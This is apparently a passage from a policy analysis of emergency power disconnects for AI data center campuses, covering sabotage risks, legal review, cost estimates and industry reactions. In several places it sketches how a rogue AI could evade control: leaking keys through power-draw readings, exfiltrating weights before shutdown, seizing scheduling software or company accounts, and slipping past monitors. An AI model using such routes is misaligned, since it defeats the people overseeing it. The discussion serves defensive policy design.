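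AI also helps with defense. Researchers at an American national laboratory used Claude to reconstruct attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Inspectors could similarly use AI to attack a copy of each disconnect before approving it.

### Inside or outside the fence

Some attackers damage electrical equipment physically instead of hacking it. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took nearly a month. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for days.

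A self-powered campus has similar weak points, such as its gas supply and outdoor transformers. People can already attack those, so a disconnect raises the physical risk only if it is easier to reach or stops more of the site at once. A roadside control box that could cut power to every hall would meet both conditions.

Breakers at the UPS outputs sit inside the buildings, behind the operator's guards. This protects them from an outsider with a rifle, but an official who comes to use them has to get past the company's employees. At nuclear plants, federal rules entitle resident inspectors to immediate access. A license for AI campuses could copy this rule and give the official a key to a locked cabinet. The official would then be another insider whom someone could bribe, threaten or impersonate.

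The signal line is harder to hide. Anyone who dug up and cut all the cables could shut down a site that needs a permission signal to keep running. If a site instead waits for a stop command, an accomplice of a rogue system could cut the cables to disable the disconnect. Where losing the signal only starts a 15-minute countdown, the resident official could stop the countdown with a key after confirming that the cause is only a cut cable.

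### A command line into an isolated site

Companies have good reasons to let as few communication lines as possible into a training campus. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't prescribe how. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and suggests completely isolated networks for work with the weights at that level.

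A disconnect conflicts with isolation less than it seems to, because the stop command is a single message that has to reach the breakers, not the computers. Engineers can send it through a data diode, an optical device that physically carries signals in only one direction. CISA recommended data diodes after the Ukraine attacks.

The trigger-holder also needs to know whether the breakers opened. A second one-way link can carry that information out of the site, but an AI system could in principle send messages through the link by varying its power draw. Suppose the link carries one meter reading per second and each reading can hide 10 bits. Leaking one terabyte of weights would take about 25,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take 26 seconds. Reporting only whether each breaker is open or closed would remove most of that channel's capacity.

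Maintenance is the bigger problem. CISA wants any remote access to industrial equipment to be temporary and under the owner's control, but an AI company that opposed the disconnect could use that control to lock out the people who maintain it. Technicians from an independent body would probably have to service the disconnect in person.

### False alarms and commercial pressure

In January 2018 a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. It then began requiring two people to approve an alert.

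False alarms about AI may be more likely because companies test their models by asking them to do alarming things. When an agent attacks a simulated network in a test, the records look much like those of a real escape. Companies could tell whoever controls the shutdown about such tests in advance, but then a company, or an agent that had taken over its accounts, could pass off a real attack as a test.

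The smart meter debate also shows how a switch installed for one purpose can attract other uses. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a short note on the Cambridge paper published on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that energy companies wanted the remote switch so they could move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment tariffs without going to court. A utility that controlled the disconnect at an AI campus might likewise use it in a billing dispute. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States in November 2024, and that a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye, followed.

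The simplest way to protect an AI disconnect from misuse is to keep the trigger away from anyone with money at stake. Competitors could still send a regulator alarming reports about each other, so whoever decides whether to cut power would need evidence from more than one source.

### What the Anthropic rulings suggest about official motives

A government can also quarrel with an AI company. In 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, that ruling still stood in mid-November,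 though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The designations rest on different laws, so the rulings don't strictly contradict each other. But at least one court concluded that officials had used a security power to punish an AI company, so the same fear about a power switch is hard to dismiss. Judges may not reliably stop such misuse, since the majority in the appeals ruling accepted the government's security argument.

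An operator's protection would therefore depend on the wording of the statute. A judge has little to examine if officials need only cite national security, but can ask for the records if officials have to show that a particular system has, say, copied its weights or resisted a shutdown command.

The appeals judges also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk to the Pentagon. The same reasoning could count against a disconnect at any campus used for military work, because whoever held the trigger could interrupt that work.

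### Speed against review

Full court review before a shutdown would be far too slow. In the xAI turbine case, it took six months just to establish that the case could go ahead. Review afterwards, which new clause 12 provides for in Britain, does more to protect the operator's money than to prevent downtime.

A possible middle course is to have a judge on call day and night. If the judge needs 30 minutes to read a short application and decide, that delay hardly matters compared with the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's statement in July 2026. But an agent already sending out a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second would finish in less than half that time.

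Officials could avoid much of this conflict by cutting the network first. One agency could order the network cut at once, on modest evidence, but would need the judge's approval to cut the power. A false alarm would then do little harm at a training campus, since the chips can keep working without an outside connection. A campus that serves customers would lose its service either way. Waiting to cut the power could give the AI system the extra half hour to damage records or equipment inside the site.

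Any approval should also have a deadline, so that an operator isn't left without power while officials look for a justification. Letting the order expire would be dangerous, because the power could come back before the problem is solved. It would be safer to keep the lockout on and require the judge to rule again within a set period, such as three days.

### When would one disconnect be worth the risk?

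A disconnect breaks even when the harm it can be expected to prevent equals the expected cost of its wrongful trips:

*n* × *s* × *H* = *w* × *C*

Here *n* is the yearly chance of a campus emergency that nothing else would stop, *s* is the chance that the disconnect works in time, and *H* is the harm a successful use prevents. The yearly chance of a wrongful trip is *w*, and the cost of such a trip is *C*.

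All the inputs below are assumptions for illustration. No one has the data to estimate them well, least of all the chance of need.

- *w* = 2%, or one wrongful trip in 50 years, from attack, error or misuse
- *C* = $50 million for lost computing, repairs and restarting
- *n* = 0.1%, or one emergency in 1,000 years of operation
- *s* = 50%, which includes the chance that someone notices in time

Wrongful trips then cost an average of $1 million a year. The disconnect works in a real emergency once in 2,000 years, so each success must avert $2 billion in harm to break even, before counting the price of the equipment. That is 20 times the economic damage that would qualify as a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. If the chance of need is one in 10,000 a year, the break-even amount rises to $20 billion.

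The same numbers can be used to choose between a fast switch and one with more checks. Suppose extra checks make wrongful trips ten times rarer but also halve the chance that the disconnect works in time. They would save $900,000 a year in wrongful trips but prevent one successful disconnection every 4,000 years on average. The checks are therefore worth adding only if a successful disconnection would avert less than $3.6 billion in damage. Someone who mainly fears a local cyberattack should want them, while someone who fears a trillion-dollar catastrophe should accept quite a few wrongful trips to get a faster switch, provided those trips don't lead operators to bypass it or lawmakers to abolish it.

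### One control system for 20 sites

If one national control room ran every disconnect, a single attack or error could stop every campus at once. In the table, 20 campuses each have the same risks as the one above, and the shared system adds an assumed 1% yearly chance that all 20 stop together. Such a shutdown would cost an assumed $5 billion, five times as much as 20 separate trips, because customers would have nowhere to move their work.

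| | 20 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost of single-site trips | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected yearly cost of stopping all 20 | Treated as zero | $50 million |
| Yearly chance of a real emergency at one of the sites | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that the disconnect works | 50% | 50% |
| Harm each success must avert to break even | $2 billion | $7 billion |

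Shared control might make the disconnect more reliable, for instance by paying for better staff. But even if it raised the chance of success to 90%, the break-even figure would fall only to about $3.9 billion. An intruder could also use the shared system to disable all 20 switches before an emergency, and training campus staff would not prevent this.

Disconnecting all the campuses at once could also harm the grid. If the 20 campuses were in one region and each ran 240 MW of computers on grid power, the disconnect would remove 4,800 MW of demand, about a quarter more than was lost in the July 2026 event in Virginia.

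Shared control has one clear use, stopping a model that runs at many sites. But officials could get most of that benefit by sending one decision to 20 separate systems, each with its own keys and its own person to confirm the order, so that an intruder would have to defeat all 20 to shut down every site.

### Safeguards and the time they take

The times in this table are estimates for a campus that has trained staff on duty.

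| Risk | Safeguard | Cost in speed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker sends a false order | Someone on site has to turn a key before the breakers can open | About 5 minutes | That person may refuse, be absent or believe a lie |
| One official makes a mistake or gives in to pressure | Two officials from separate institutions approve the order | About 5 minutes, if both have deputies on call | Both may answer to the same political leader |
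| An intruder trips many sites at once | Each site has its own line, keys and receiver | None at one site; 100 minutes if one team handles 20 sites in turn | All the receivers may share a design flaw |
| Officials act on a false alarm | The network goes off first, and the operator has time to object before the power does | 15 minutes for the power, none for the network | The system can do damage inside the site meanwhile |
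| Officials misuse the switch in secret | A court keeps a log that neither side can alter | None | A log can't prevent the first misuse |
| Someone disables the switch | Locked cabinets, tamper alarms and quarterly tests | None | Tampering may go unnoticed between tests |

The manual steps depend on people who have practiced them. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Cutting the power by hand takes minutes, but bringing a campus back online could take much longer after an attack like Ukraine's, in which the intruders also wrecked the controls.

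With all these safeguards in place, two officials would take 5 minutes to approve the order, and the person on site would take another 5 to check it and turn the key. The network would go off at 10 minutes. The halls would start to lose power at 25 minutes, and all would be off just before 27, compared with less than 7 minutes in the earlier sequence for the same 240 MW of computers. An agent that began copying a one-terabyte model out at 10 gigabits per second when the order went out would transfer three quarters of it before the network went off.

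## Why do operators object, and what would they accept?

Data center companies have argued at length about losing grid power in a shortage (curtailment), but have said much less about officials stopping their computers because of a dangerous AI system. No large operator appears to have publicly opposed a disconnect inside a self-powered campus. The curtailment dispute is the best guide to how they would react, and there delay seems to worry them more than occasionally losing power.

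### Complaints about curtailment

While Texas lawmakers debated Senate Bill 6, developers lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could turn off their grid power, Inside Climate News reported. They got it only in a voluntary program, in which ERCOT buys reductions in demand competitively. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) notes that this program excludes customers that already respond to prices or take part in another reliability service. Developers have no such guarantee for firm load shed, because a grid operator close to a blackout can't wait a day.

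The industry's main lobbying group, the Data Center Coalition, said afterwards that the law "did not fully address all our key concerns". It worried about projects already under way and data centers that host services for hospitals, emergency responders and banks. Chris Crosby, who runs the builder Compass Datacenters, was more positive because the law sets out in advance what happens in emergencies that may last a few hours a year.

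Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, complained about a different part of the law. Some private deals between a power plant and a data center now need a 120-day study by ERCOT and up to 60 days of review by the state commission. According to Inside Climate News, Crusoe's lawyers called this unfair to developers who had invested billions and promised delivery dates before they knew about the extra 180 days. They also asked the commission whether the rules covered projects already waiting to connect.

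A rough calculation suggests that a half-year delay would affect far more rent than a six-hour shutdown. A campus with 240 MW of computers has about 120,000 AI chips at 2 kilowatts each. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the campus earns $300,000 an hour, or about $1.3 billion in 180 days. A six-hour shutdown would cost it $1.8 million. The developer can still earn rent after a delay, but newer chips may have pushed the price down by then.

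PJM met stronger opposition in 2025, when it suggested a class of service in which new data centers would have no power plants reserved for them and would lose power first in a shortage. The Data Center Coalition objected that this discriminated against one kind of customer and went beyond PJM's authority, and PJM made the service voluntary. FERC rejected most of PJM's later plan in October 2026 for much the same reasons.

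### Reactions to an AI shutdown power

Some people in the industry support a shutdown power. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud provider Civo, called the House of Lords proposal "a necessary safeguard", according to Kelly. But he also wants the government to favor British-built technology in its purchasing, which would help Civo compete with much larger American companies.

Kairinos, an industry commentator quoted by TechRound, argued that shutdown should be a last resort and that companies can't rely on a government switch to manage their AI risks. Kairinos said people have already missed the warning signs by the time a system needs to be switched off entirely. That is a good reason to invest in monitoring, but a disconnect is still needed for the cases that monitoring misses.

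The British government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says the government argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if the same systems remained available or were developed elsewhere. This argument works well against blocking users' access to a foreign model, but it is weaker when the dangerous system runs in a British data center, because a shutdown would take away the computers the system is using. It would be weaker still in the United States, where companies develop many of the most capable models.

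Operators could also object that they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The wording of the law could settle all three points.

Customers may also dislike the switch. Kelly cites a survey by the software company Proton in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. The context was a possible American order cutting off cloud services in Europe, and Proton sells European alternatives, so the figure is weak evidence of how customers would view a narrow emergency power. Still, it suggests that a cloud company would have to explain the switch to its customers.

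### What an outage costs

The most widely quoted cost figure is $740,357, the average for an unplanned outage across 63 American data centers in a 2016 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. It included lost revenue, business disruption and idle workers' time. Emerson Network Power, which sold backup equipment, paid for the study. In a 2023 survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, 54% of operators said their latest significant outage had cost more than $100,000, and 16% said more than $1 million.

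Both surveys covered mostly conventional sites, where a failure interrupts payments or office work and a company may lose far more than the rent on its servers. Neither measured a deliberate shutdown at a large AI campus. At the hypothetical 240 MW campus, lost rent alone would exceed the Ponemon average in two and a half hours, but if the campus only trains models, a shutdown would not interrupt responses to customers.

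Training runs already stop often. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day, mostly by hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful work, since engineers could restart it from a saved copy. Shutting down a whole campus is much more disruptive than replacing one faulty chip, but the main loss is still idle time.

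Service contracts increase the cost of a shutdown for a company that rents out servers. Amazon's standard terms, for example, give customers a 30% credit when a server's availability falls below 99% in a month and a full credit below 95%. In a 30-day month, those thresholds equal 7.2 and 36 hours of downtime. Such contracts usually exclude events outside the provider's reasonable control, which may include a government order. The large leases between campus developers and AI companies are private, so outsiders cannot tell who would bear the loss.

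Crusoe's claim that fast shutdowns can damage servers is plausible, but the company appears to have given no public figure for the damage. Sudden power loss can corrupt data, and old power supplies sometimes fail when they restart. In the Ponemon study, equipment was among the smallest costs, but that finding may not apply to AI servers, which are denser and often liquid-cooled. Operators who want a slower shutdown could support their case with test results. Keeping the cooling pumps running after the chips lose power would prevent overheating, the most obvious danger.

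### Separating hospitals from training runs

The Data Center Coalition's concern about hospitals and emergency services is harder to resolve with money. The exemption in Senate Bill 6 for dangers to life on site doesn't cover patients who depend on hospital records stored in a data center, because those patients are elsewhere.

An operator can reduce this danger by putting critical services in their own hall, with a separate UPS, cooling and network connection. Suppose these services use 12 of the campus's 240 MW. If they are spread across all eight halls, shutting down any hall interrupts some of them. Moving them into their own hall would let officials cut power to the training halls and leave the hospitals' servers running.

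No operator appears to have published the cost of separation. As an illustration, suppose the separate hall needs 3 MW of spare electrical and cooling capacity that it could otherwise have shared, at $12 million per megawatt. That would add $36 million, or a little over 1% of the $2.9 billion that the buildings and their equipment, excluding chips, would cost at the same rate. Separation would cost more at an existing site, where staff would have to move running services.

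Software can separate flexible jobs from critical ones without moving either. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs marked as flexible. This approach suits a grid shortage, but in an AI emergency, a system that had taken over the scheduling software could mark its own jobs as critical.

A dangerous model might need only eight chips, so it could also keep running in a protected hall, among the hospital servers. The safest design would keep AI chips out of that hall and block any connection from the training halls. If the critical services need AI chips, the hall needs its own disconnect, and officials should need stronger evidence to use it.

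### Financing, relocation and liability

Lenders want to know that a campus will earn enough to repay its debt. Under the earlier assumptions about wrongful trips, losses would average $1 million a year, which is small compared with the debt on a campus that cost billions. But a month-long shutdown would cost $216 million in rent and might let the tenant leave. A firm deadline for judicial review, or insurance against long shutdowns, would help lenders more than a promise that shutdowns will be rare.

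Clear rules can make financing easier. Maria Faconti, an energy lawyer at K&L Gates, told Inside Climate News that Senate Bill 6 had given her clients and their investors some clarity. She added, "I don't think SB 6 has slowed development in Texas by any means."

The number of projects waiting to connect in Texas supports her. Before the law passed, the power and data center industries warned that it could discourage business. A few months after it passed, large customers had asked ERCOT for 189 GW, and about a year later the queue had reached 474 GW. Many of these requests are speculative or duplicate projects planned elsewhere, so the increase doesn't prove the law had no effect, but it does make a large exodus unlikely. However, developers put up with curtailment because Texas offered them power quickly, and an AI disconnect would bring them no power.

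Some evidence from Britain suggests that rules can affect where companies build. At a UK Parliament hearing, a committee member said that OpenAI had shelved its Stargate UK project and had cited energy costs and AI regulation as reasons. Britain's electricity is expensive, so it is hard to know how much the regulation mattered. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those figures cover model releases, and a company can release a model in a country without building a campus there.

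Liability is the easiest objection to meet. An operator that obeys a shutdown order could face claims from its tenants, who may face claims from their own customers. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from such claims when they obey its orders, and a disconnect law could copy that protection. The protection should not cover harm from the AI system itself, or a company could escape liability for its own carelessness by waiting for officials to step in.

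### Would the cost be minimal?

Supporters of new clause 12 told the House of Commons that compliance costs would be "minimal", but Hansard records no estimate to support this. Alex Sobel argued that one major AI-driven attack could cost far more than putting the powers in place at every affected site, and Melanie Ward made a similar comparison with major cyberattacks.

MPs said the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, cost at least £32.7 million, and a 2020 attack on Redcar and Cleveland council cost more than £10 million. Criminals carried out both attacks, and shutting down an AI data center would not have stopped either. So the figures illustrate how expensive cyberattacks can be, but they are not evidence of how much the switch would save.

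A rough estimate for the 240 MW campus supports the claim, at least for new sites. The campus would need trips and lockouts on 96 UPS outputs and 96 bypasses, which would cost $9.6 million at an assumed $50,000 each. Three communication links, at the highest price that Ropp recorded for a utility project, would add $1.8 million. The total of $11.4 million is about 0.1% of the cost of a $10 billion campus, including its chips.

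The clause's drills and secure channel would add running costs. Keeping two trained people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, or $2 million a year at $200,000 each. After six years, the staff would have cost more than the equipment. At an existing campus, engineers might also have to switch off each hall for a day to install the disconnect, which would cost $7.2 million in lost rent across the eight halls. These amounts are small for the largest campuses but could be a burden for a 5 MW data center.

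### Bargains that operators have accepted

Operators have accepted interruptions when they got something in return, usually a faster connection. The Data Center Coalition's *PGRR Comments* (2026), filed with ERCOT in May, concern data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant. The coalition wrote that the state commission can impose flexibility conditions on these sites if reliability requires it, and listed the sites' availability for emergency curtailment as a benefit to the grid. In exchange, it wanted ERCOT to meet the approval deadlines in Senate Bill 6. It warned that projects that missed a March cutoff might wait until January 2029 or later for power.

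The coalition wrote this before the commission's order on the second Goodnight data center, and its members may not have expected conditions that strict. Still, the industry's main lobbying group had said that curtailment by an outside party can be an acceptable condition of doing business.

*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) describes similar negotiations between data center companies and utilities, although experts told Trabish that the two sides still lacked common operating guidelines.

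Google has gone further than most operators by agreeing to reduce its data centers' power use when the grid is under strain, mainly by limiting machine-learning work. It announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority in August 2025, after trying this with a utility in Omaha, Nebraska, the year before. Google offers the arrangement only at certain sites, because services such as Search and some cloud customers need very reliable power.

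In these agreements, Google decides which jobs to slow down. An external disconnect would take that choice away, so Google's willingness to delay some training is only weak evidence that it would accept such a disconnect. The engineering is more relevant, because a company that has learned to pause its training safely would lose less in an emergency shutdown.

### The companies' own shutdown systems

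AI companies have also built ways to stop their own systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a procedure in which one AI monitors the written reasoning of others and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Axios reports that staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants the most serious cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

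Under this rule, employees pause an agent when they are uncertain about it, without first having to prove that it is dangerous. An agent could still copy a model out within those 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, earlier detection would have helped more than any power switch. But OpenAI made that assessment knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

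Anthropic's tests show how much a monitor can miss. The company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. Testers from the nonprofit METR later found more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, a product that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. This is far more precise than cutting the power to a data hall, but it can't stop an agent that has obtained other credentials or moved outside the system.

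Company systems and an external disconnect could work together. A law could require the company's alarm to alert the trigger-holder and the company's staff at the same time. If the staff neither paused the system nor showed that the alarm was false within a set time, the trigger-holder could order a shutdown. The company would get the first chance to act, and officials would need more than a vague suspicion to use the switch. If the alarm never sounded, officials would fall back on reports from victims.

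### What a self-powered site might want

A self-powered campus has little to gain from the deals that grid customers accept. It doesn't need a faster grid connection, and a utility has no reason to pay for a shutdown that frees no grid power, so the government would have to offer something else.

Faster permits would probably be the most attractive offer. If a state promised a decision six months earlier to any campus that installed a disconnect, the hypothetical 240 MW site could earn about $1.3 billion in rent in those six months. Even if most of that rent were only received sooner, and not added to the total, the benefit could easily exceed the $11.4 million for the equipment. The state would have to hire more reviewers to decide faster without skipping pollution and safety checks. The offer would give no incentive to a developer like xAI, which started its turbines without waiting for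 a permit.

A tax break tied to the disconnect could also persuade developers, but one that covered all their chips would cost far more than the switch. A credit for the equipment and staff would be cheaper, at $31.4 million over ten years based on the figures above.

Compensation for wrongful shutdowns would address operators' fear of misuse more directly. Under the figures assumed for wrongful trips, it would cost the public an average of $1 million a year per campus. It would also give officials a financial reason to be careful. But paying for every shutdown would reward operators whose own negligence caused the emergency. New clause 12 in the UK Parliament text leaves compensation to the High Court and also allows the court to impose additional requirements on the operator.

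American companies might also accept a power disconnect in return for one national rulebook. Ted Lieu, who became chair-elect of the House Democratic caucus in November, has asked the industry whether it would prefer federal rules or rules from 50 states. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That list doesn't include disconnects, so a state could probably still require its own, and Congress would have to add them to make the offer worth much. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further.
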